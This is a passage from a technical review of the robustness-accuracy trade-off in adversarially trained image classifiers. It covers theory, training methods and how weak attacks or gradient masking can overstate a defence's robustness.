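On this view, robustness lowers accuracy because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one weight features differently. When the features are independent and feature i has mean ±μᵢ and variance λᵢ, the weight that maximises clean accuracy is μᵢ/λᵢ, while the weight that maximises robust accuracy is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's budget. A feature with a small mean and very little noise gets a large weight under the first formula. An attacker can easily overwhelm such a feature, so the τ in the second formula reduces its weight.

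For example, suppose one feature has mean ±1.5 and standard deviation 1, while another has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Without an attack, the second feature is the better predictor, with 97.7% accuracy compared with 93.3% for the first. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.227 can move the second feature from its mean past zero. The best weights for clean inputs, 1.5 and 20, give 99.4% clean and 75.1% robust accuracy. The best weights against this attacker, 1.36 and 1.82, give 96.0% clean and 91.6% robust accuracy. No other classifier of any kind has higher robust accuracy on these data, so no classifier can have both 99.4% clean and 91.6% robust accuracy.

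Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks from image datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume that inputs occur throughout the input space and that the probability of each class changes smoothly across it, rather than assuming normal distributions. In a narrow region where the more likely class switches from one to the other and back, a classifier can keep the boundaries, but then an attacker can push nearby inputs across them. Or it can erase the boundaries by giving one answer throughout the region, which makes it wrong about part of the region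 even without an attack. For some attack sizes, a method with the best possible guarantee for clean error cannot also have the best one for error under attack. These are worst-case results over a large family of distributions, so a particular dataset may be much easier.

A third result limits how much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the best clean one. Its measure, geometric accuracy, is the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions where they are farthest apart. This distance is at most proportional to √ε in general, and to ε if the best clean boundary is smooth. For a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy shrinks faster, roughly with ε², because inputs near the boundary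 are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

This proof covers classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. It assumes continuous data distributions in which one class becomes steadily more likely with distance from the boundary. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier impossibility results for simple classifiers, and they include the 2018 theorem by Tsipras and colleagues among these, but that theorem covers every classifier. The two results are consistent because the strong feature in the Tsipras theorem takes only two values, so its distribution isn't continuous.

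### What this means for a new loss

The 2018 theorem covers every possible setting of a network's weights. On data that meet its assumptions, no loss function, including one computed on unaltered images, can produce substantial robustness with no drop in clean accuracy (Claim A). A paper that reported such a result on the artificial dataset would have to contain an error, most likely an attack too weak to find the harmful changes.

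Claim B remains possible because the theorem sets a ceiling for all methods, and adversarial training may not reach it. If p = 0.95 and an adversarially trained model had 90% clean and 80% robust accuracy, a better loss could improve both figures. Claim C also remains possible, as the averaging classifier's 99.7% robust accuracy at ε = 0.003 illustrates.

Kumano's theorem about lost clean accuracy covers only one architecture with adversarial training, but its underlying formula for the best robust classifier applies to any architecture or loss on the same normally distributed data.

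### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The 2018 model's conclusion depends on p being less than 1, so that the robust feature alone cannot identify every input. If p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Measurements of the distance between images of different classes suggest that common datasets may be close to this case at the usual perturbation budgets. People also seem to recognise objects without relying on fragile patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people can't use those patterns.

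Existing robust models give a rough lower bound on p. The best CIFAR-10 transformer from Huang and colleagues has 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. If CIFAR-10 behaved like the artificial dataset, the theorem would allow those figures only if p were at least 0.937. The bound is rough because the theorem concerns two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Better robust models can raise the bound, but they cannot show that p is less than 1.

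The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% clean accuracy with standard training and 99.36% with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, where the robust model had 95.05% accuracy under attack. At a budget of 0.3, its clean accuracy fell to 97.37%. The digits therefore contain robust features good enough to avoid a conflict between robustness and accuracy at 0.1, though perhaps not at 0.3.

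Another of their experiments fits the theory better. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the standard model's clean accuracy overtook the robust model's. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, one might expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. But the experiment went no further than the full datasets, so it doesn't show what would happen with far more images.

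The assumptions behind the newer proofs are harder to reconcile with photographs. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur everywhere in the input space, including all along the boundary between classes, but nearly all random grids of pixels look like noise. If real images leave empty space between classes, a classifier can put its boundary there without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) in which a classifier can be nearly optimal in both clean and robust accuracy when the data have a simple, low-dimensional structure.

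The reassuring result from Morris and colleagues is no easier to apply. For a smooth boundary, the limit on the distance is ε times the number of input dimensions times a constant. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the first two factors multiply to about 96. No two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the limit is informative only if the constant is below about 0.01. Their version for finite data would require so many training images that the number has nearly 7,000 digits.

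Therefore, neither the proofs that robustness conflicts with accuracy nor the proof of a small loss of accuracy settles whether robust image classifiers must be less accurate. Zhao's (2026) survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the trade-off only for some distributions and lists as an open question whether robust training can keep useful non-robust features.

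## The view that the cost comes from data, models and training methods

Other researchers think that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for datasets such as CIFAR-10. In their view, adversarial training fails to find it because it uses too few images, too limited a network or a poorly chosen objective. If so, better data, networks or losses could remove the drop in clean accuracy.

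### Distances between images of different classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that for such data there is always a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input of class y is at distance 0 from class y and at least 2r from every other class. After an attacker moves it by at most r, it is still within r of class y and at least r from every other class, so no other class becomes nearer than y.

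An attacker with budget ε therefore can't defeat this classifier if classes are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test to training image |
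|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair with different labels differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. The MNIST classes remain separated even at a budget of 0.3, where Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

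Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent. However, their theorem requires the classes to be separated across the whole distribution, and they could measure only a sample. They acknowledge this but argue that near-identical images with different labels must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because inputs with many features tend to be far apart anyway. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, two inputs with different labels almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. A sample of 50,000 inputs would look very well separated relative to the perturbation budget of 0.06, yet the trade-off provably exists on that dataset. Large distances between sampled images therefore don't show that the loss of accuracy is avoidable.

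In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so human vision is already an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

### A robust classifier that no one can learn

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this for a constructed family of datasets. In the version for 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are random values of +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 4,194,304 combinations. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign equals the label.

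A linear classifier that reads only the last feature is always right, and so is a classifier that applies the rule to the first 22 features. The second classifier is also robust, because small changes can't flip those features. An attacker can set the last feature to zero, so robust classification requires learning the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations of the first 22 features, and on the rest a learning algorithm can do no better than chance. Averaged over all possible rules, any learning algorithm therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 50.6%, though a clean accuracy of 100% is easy to reach.

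Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data always solves the problem if inputs are bounded and a sufficiently robust classifier exists. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of images needed for their general guarantee is about 3,700 digits long. This is a worst-case figure, and real images are surely easier, but we can infer little about how much data is needed to learn a robust classifier from the fact that one exists.

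### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a large gap in data requirements on a much simpler problem. Two classes have normally distributed inputs with d features. Each feature's mean has a magnitude of about 1 and opposite signs in the two classes, and its noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). A learner can estimate the means by averaging n labelled examples and use the estimates as the weights of a linear classifier.

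Each weight then has an error of about σ/√n. On a clean input, the errors in different features mostly cancel, and a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. An attacker can make the errors add up by changing every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which moves the score by about εdσ/√n, compared with a typical clean score of d. The attack stops working only when n is larger than roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs at least this many examples, up to a factor of order log d.

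This explains low robust accuracy, but not why clean accuracy should fall. Raghunathan and colleagues show how it can, using an example in which adding correctly labelled data makes a model worse. Suppose a quantity depends on three features with true weights (1, 0, 0), and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. From one training input, (0, 0, 1), it learns the weights (0, 0, 0). If it also has to fit the altered input (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is 1, it chooses (0.5, 0.5, 0), which improves the first weight but makes the second worse. If the second feature has nine times the variance of the first, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. One more suitable example would determine all three weights and remove the error.

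On this view, adversarial training adds constraints near the training images, and a model trained on too little data satisfies them in a way that makes its predictions elsewhere less accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they enlarged the training set, as this view predicts.

They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard model labels extra images and the robust model learns to agree with those labels. They proved that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size, with the largest gains at small sizes. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* why the extra images don't need human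 labels. Robust error splits into ordinary error and instability under attack, and instability can be measured without knowing the right answer.

More data does not always shrink the gap steadily. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two simple data models that extra examples can first widen the gap between robust and standard models, and worked out when the gap begins to close. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data lowers a robust model's clean accuracy. These results could explain why the gap shrank on CIFAR-10, while in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues standard models overtook robust ones as the training set grew.

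Prach and Lampert tested the effect of data on real images, using networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does. This limit makes it possible to compute certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points with total computation held constant. Adding computation without adding data helped much less.

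They also looked for a counterpart of the tiny feature in their theorem. Removing the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most left only about 2% of the variation, yet a standard network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network given only the 16 directions of greatest variation fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. CIFAR-10 contains faint patterns that generalise well and strong ones that generalise poorly. The same pattern would be expected if robustness itself required lower accuracy. The disagreement is over whether more images would let a network learn equally accurate rules from the strong patterns.

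### Too simple a network

Nakkiran proposed in 2019 that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than accurate ones. If a family of networks contains an accurate classifier but none that is both accurate and robust, every network in it will lack one or the other, however much data it trains on. In experiments by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, larger ImageNet networks lost less clean accuracy than smaller ones, which fits this explanation.

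Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so they are unlikely to be too simple. Yang and colleagues' results support this objection. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.51% and 43.51% for test images. Prach and Lampert likewise trained networks to near-perfect certified accuracy on the training set. They add that this shows only that the networks have enough capacity for the existing data, and that larger datasets would require larger networks.

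Recent theory describes conditions under which an adversarially trained network generalises well despite fitting its training set. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer on images divided into patches, one of which identifies the class while the others are noise. If the identifying patch is strong enough and the perturbation budget is moderate, adversarial training brings both clean and robust error close to zero. However, they assume that every image has a robust feature that always identifies its class, and it is disputed whether this is true of photographs.

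### TRADES and the weight on robustness

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

minimise over θ: E[L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x+δ))]

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. This term penalises any change in the model's output under attack, whether or not the output was right. With β = 0 this is standard training, and a larger β puts more weight on stability. The second term requires a search for harmful changes to the image, so TRADES is an adversarial loss.

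Yang and colleagues trained models with three values of β and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD, using a perturbation radius of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
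| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 90.33% | 82.25% |

On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, a move along the robustness-accuracy frontier. Raising β to 6 lowered both. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 improved both, so the model with β = 1 was not on the frontier. Most of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already appeared at β = 1.

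Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout also helped the standard model, but the gap in clean accuracy between the two models still fell by about a third, from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout added only 0.9 points of clean accuracy.

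### Excess margins and hard examples

Adversarial training may also push the decision boundary farther from some training images than the budget requires, into regions that belong to other classes, as Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue. Their method, HAT, limits this excess margin. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that HAT has 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, against 56.56% and 25.02% for ordinary adversarial training. HAT gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy, so it may have moved along the frontier between the two rather than improved it.

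Wang and colleagues looked for training images that don't need the full perturbation. They selected CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training perturbations for these boundary images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable setting raised its clean accuracy. Weakening them for the other images seriously reduced robustness.

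Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary images. It also makes two randomly cropped or recoloured versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. An added loss term encourages the network's prediction for the blend to match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. This term is meant to let the network's internal features change gradually with the input, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

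Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) blame a different set of images, those that a network keeps getting wrong during training. They trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images of CIFAR-10. With standard training, the two sets gave almost equal test accuracy, 77.60% and 78.46%. With adversarial training, the hard set gave only 19.92% clean accuracy and below-chance robust accuracy, while the easy set gave 61.63% clean accuracy.

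Lee and colleagues infer that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them. When they removed the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. These images evidently improve clean accuracy through patterns that fail under attack, much as Tsipras and colleagues would expect. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels, assigning less probability to the labelled class the harder the image is. This reduces the pressure on the network to memorise them.

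The table compares both 2026 methods with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, while Lee and colleagues used a faster, related attack.

| Method | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| Robust alignment | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
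| Robust alignment | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
| Robust alignment | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% → 59.89% | 27.27% → 27.81% |
| Softer labels for hard images | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% |
| Softer labels for hard images | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.88% → 62.95% | 27.36% → 29.33% |
| Softer labels for hard images | SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.96% → 92.94% | 35.20% → 42.01% |

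Both methods improve on ordinary adversarial training, which therefore did not make the best use of its data. But the gains are mostly in robust accuracy. With either method, WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains more than eight points below Bunzel's 96.00% baseline.

### Attacks that change what an image shows

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the original label, even if the attacked image no longer fits that label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had people classify CIFAR-10 images in a small test, after AutoAttack had altered the images to fool a very robust network. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because the rest no longer fit their labels. One attacked image of a horse, for example, no longer looked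 like a horse to the people in the test.

This qualifies both arguments for the existence of a perfect classifier. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, people are not fully robust by the usual definition. Photographs of different classes are far apart, but an altered photograph can look to people like another class without being close to any other photograph in the dataset.

Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the definition of robustness creates part of the conflict. It requires a model to give the same answer for every altered image within the budget, even though the true probability of each class may change across those images. They proposed comparing the model's probabilities for each altered image with the true probabilities for that same image. Under this definition, a model that matched the true probabilities everywhere would have no robust error, and no classifier could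 have higher clean accuracy. But no one knows the true probabilities for altered images, so a training method has to estimate them.

### Generated images and the limits of scale

Training on generated images has reduced the drop in clean accuracy more than any other change. Huang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 that predate their own feature-matching method. All but the first row come from the same basic recipe of TRADES combined with images from a diffusion model.

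| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The second row, which used a million generated images, has almost seven points more clean accuracy and nearly nine points more robust accuracy than the first, though the two rows also differ in network and training length. Gains in both measures show that the first row's results were not a fixed limit on the tradeoff between them.

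The diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 alone, so the 50,000 original images must have held more usable information than ordinary adversarial training extracted from them. Huang and colleagues' feature matching also suggests this. Without any generated images, it raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. Too little data and a poor training method are therefore hard to separate as explanations, because a better method can partly make up for missing images.

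Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. For good generators, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at roughly the same rate, so data and network size limit robustness together.

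Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% robust accuracy, three percentage points above the previous record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will plateau near 90%, about the human level in their test. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips at the time. The forecast covers only robust accuracy, so it does not directly estimate the loss of clean accuracy at that scale. It suggests that scale alone is an impractical way to close the remaining gap.

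### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without retraining either model, by averaging the probabilities of a standard classifier and a robust one:

p(k) = (1 − α) · p_standard(k) + α · p_robust(k)

Suppose the robust classifier has weight α in the mixture and, under every permitted attack, gives the correct class a probability at least m higher than any other class's. At worst, the attacker makes the standard classifier put all its probability on one wrong class. The correct class still wins in the mixture if αm > 1 − α, so m must exceed (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, a lead of 0.67 is enough.

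The same threshold determines the gain in clean accuracy. When the robust classifier gets an unaltered image wrong, a standard classifier that is fully confident in the right class can correct the mixture's prediction if the wrong class leads by less than 0.67. Mixing therefore works well when the robust classifier has high confidence in its correct predictions and low confidence in its wrong ones. It requires running two networks. The robust one normally comes from adversarial training, so a good mixture is not evidence that a loss on unaltered images can produce robustness.

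### What a new loss could repair

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because of its objective, a new loss could reduce the drop. Excess margins, memorised hard images and labels that no longer fit attacked images are all faults of the objective. Lee and colleagues changed only the loss, by using softer labels, and gained about two points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same clean accuracy.

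A new loss can't always make up for a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues and Prach and Lampert prove lower bounds on the training data needed for robustness, which apply to every learning algorithm, whatever loss it minimises and whether or not it searches for attacks. On the data distributions these bounds cover, a new loss can keep clean accuracy high, but it can't also deliver robustness until the training set is large enough. Prach and Lampert found a similar limit in experiments on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture, one loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy, but they found none that gave both.

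If scarce data are the main problem, the benefit of a better loss should shrink as data become plentiful. Huang and colleagues' results for IKL, a modified Kullback–Leibler loss for adversarial training, fit this prediction. Without generated images, IKL raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9. With 20 million generated images and a slightly different network, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4.

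## How a model can appear robust when it is not

Nearly all robust accuracies for real images come from running an attack and counting the images on which it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can all change at once, and no search can try every combination. Any harmful change the attack does find proves that the model is vulnerable on that image. A stronger attack may succeed on more images, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

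A weak attack inflates measured robust accuracy but not clean accuracy, so it can make the trade-off seem to disappear. In 2019, Wang and Zhang published a variant of adversarial training with 92.82% clean and 66.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It seemed to beat the wide network of Mądry and colleagues by almost 6 points of clean accuracy and 20 of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020) used stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured robust accuracy of 26.93% for Wang and Zhang's model and 44.04% for the older network.

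### Gradient masking in a small calculation

Very large logits are enough to cause gradient masking, so that gradients no longer lead an attack to the harmful changes that exist.

Take a model with two classes, and let m be the correct class's logit minus the other one. Now multiply both logits by a constant s. The larger logit is still the larger, so every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image becomes

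−s(1 − p) · ∇m, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−sm))

Here p is the probability of the correct class and ∇m is the gradient of the unscaled lead m. Suppose m = 4 for some image and an attacker could lower m by 5 within the budget. A successful attack then exists for any s, but the gradient shrinks rapidly as s grows.

| Scale s | Scaled lead | 1 − p | Multiplier on ∇m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
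| 10 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 30 | 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But single precision, a common number format for neural networks, can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient in the last row is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the image counts as robust.

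Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Other attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had largely avoided the error. Large logits can arise even when no one intends to hide gradients, because scaling up the logits of a correctly classified image always lowers its cross-entropy.

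Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking. The defence may include operations with no useful derivative, behave randomly, or run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on such effects, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

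One attack targets defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker runs the cleaning step as usual but computes the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. This gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is usually good enough to find a change that fools the classifier.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, with no settings for the user to tune. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

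| Attack | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD on a logit ratio | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | Very large logits |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, using gradients of the logits | A loss whose gradient vanishes |
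| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | Missing or misleading gradients |

The logit ratio divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 4, 0 and −4, it is 4/8, or 0.5. Multiplying all three by 30 gives 120/240, which is still 0.5, so scaling the logits no longer weakens the attack. AutoAttack uses a slightly modified ratio for attacks that target a particular class.

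In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The other model scored 0.03 points above its published figure.

No single attack was reliable on every model. One model, trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but zero under the logit-ratio attack. On another model, which had discontinuous outputs, FAB found no harmful changes and the two Auto-PGD attacks left robust accuracy at 32% or more. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%, and combining all four attacks lowered it to 18.50%. Even the combined result overestimated the model's robustness, since a longer run of Square Attack reached 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

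General-purpose attacks stronger than AutoAttack now exist. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defences. They point out that AutoAttack doesn't measure how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and evidence that TRADES masks gradients at some training settings. Adversarially trained models therefore also need careful testing.

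### Warning signs

An attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who can't, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use comparisons of this kind to detect faulty tests. The main warning signs are:

- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, or random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
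- Transferred attacks do better than direct ones. In a transferred attack, the attacker finds harmful changes on a similar model and then tries them on the defended one.
- An attack with many steps does no better than an attack with one.
- Accuracy stays high at very large budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

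A model can appear robust because the attack used too few steps. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, but once it has enough steps, doubling them should not lower robust accuracy further. If it does, the original attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with full access to the model usually need no more than 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255, though in some cases researchers have needed a million.

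A model can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test anyway, including for models that add random noise.

### Models that behave randomly

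Some defences add noise to the image or transform it at random each time they classify it. A gradient from one run depends on that run's random choices and may be of little use on the next. Attackers therefore average gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. If t is the random transformation and f is the classifier, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the average of the sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the model's average output. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and averaging 100 independent gradients cuts it to a tenth. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against ME-Net, a defence that randomises its inputs. Without adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 18.2%, compared with a published 40.8%.

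Carlini and colleagues suggest testing the attack by fixing the model's random choices. If the attack still fails, it is probably flawed.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence, shows how much these details matter. Without adversarial training, it reached 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then rescales those predictions and takes the third-highest score for each class.

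In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues built a stronger attack in stages and tested it on 100 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adding transfer from a copy that takes a plain average instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
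| Adding averaging over randomness | 27.5% |
| Adding more averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% |

They also tested the original attack on a version of the model whose last layer they had retrained so that every image had a harmful change nearby. The attack found only 60% of these changes, which showed that it was too weak. The defence's creators had argued for its robustness partly by showing that changes aimed at a class such as "cat" looked like cats. Robust models often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a fragile model can have it too.

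A bug in their own first attempt instead made the defence look weaker than it was, because it allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the attack stays within its limits, so they now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

### When a defence needs its own attack

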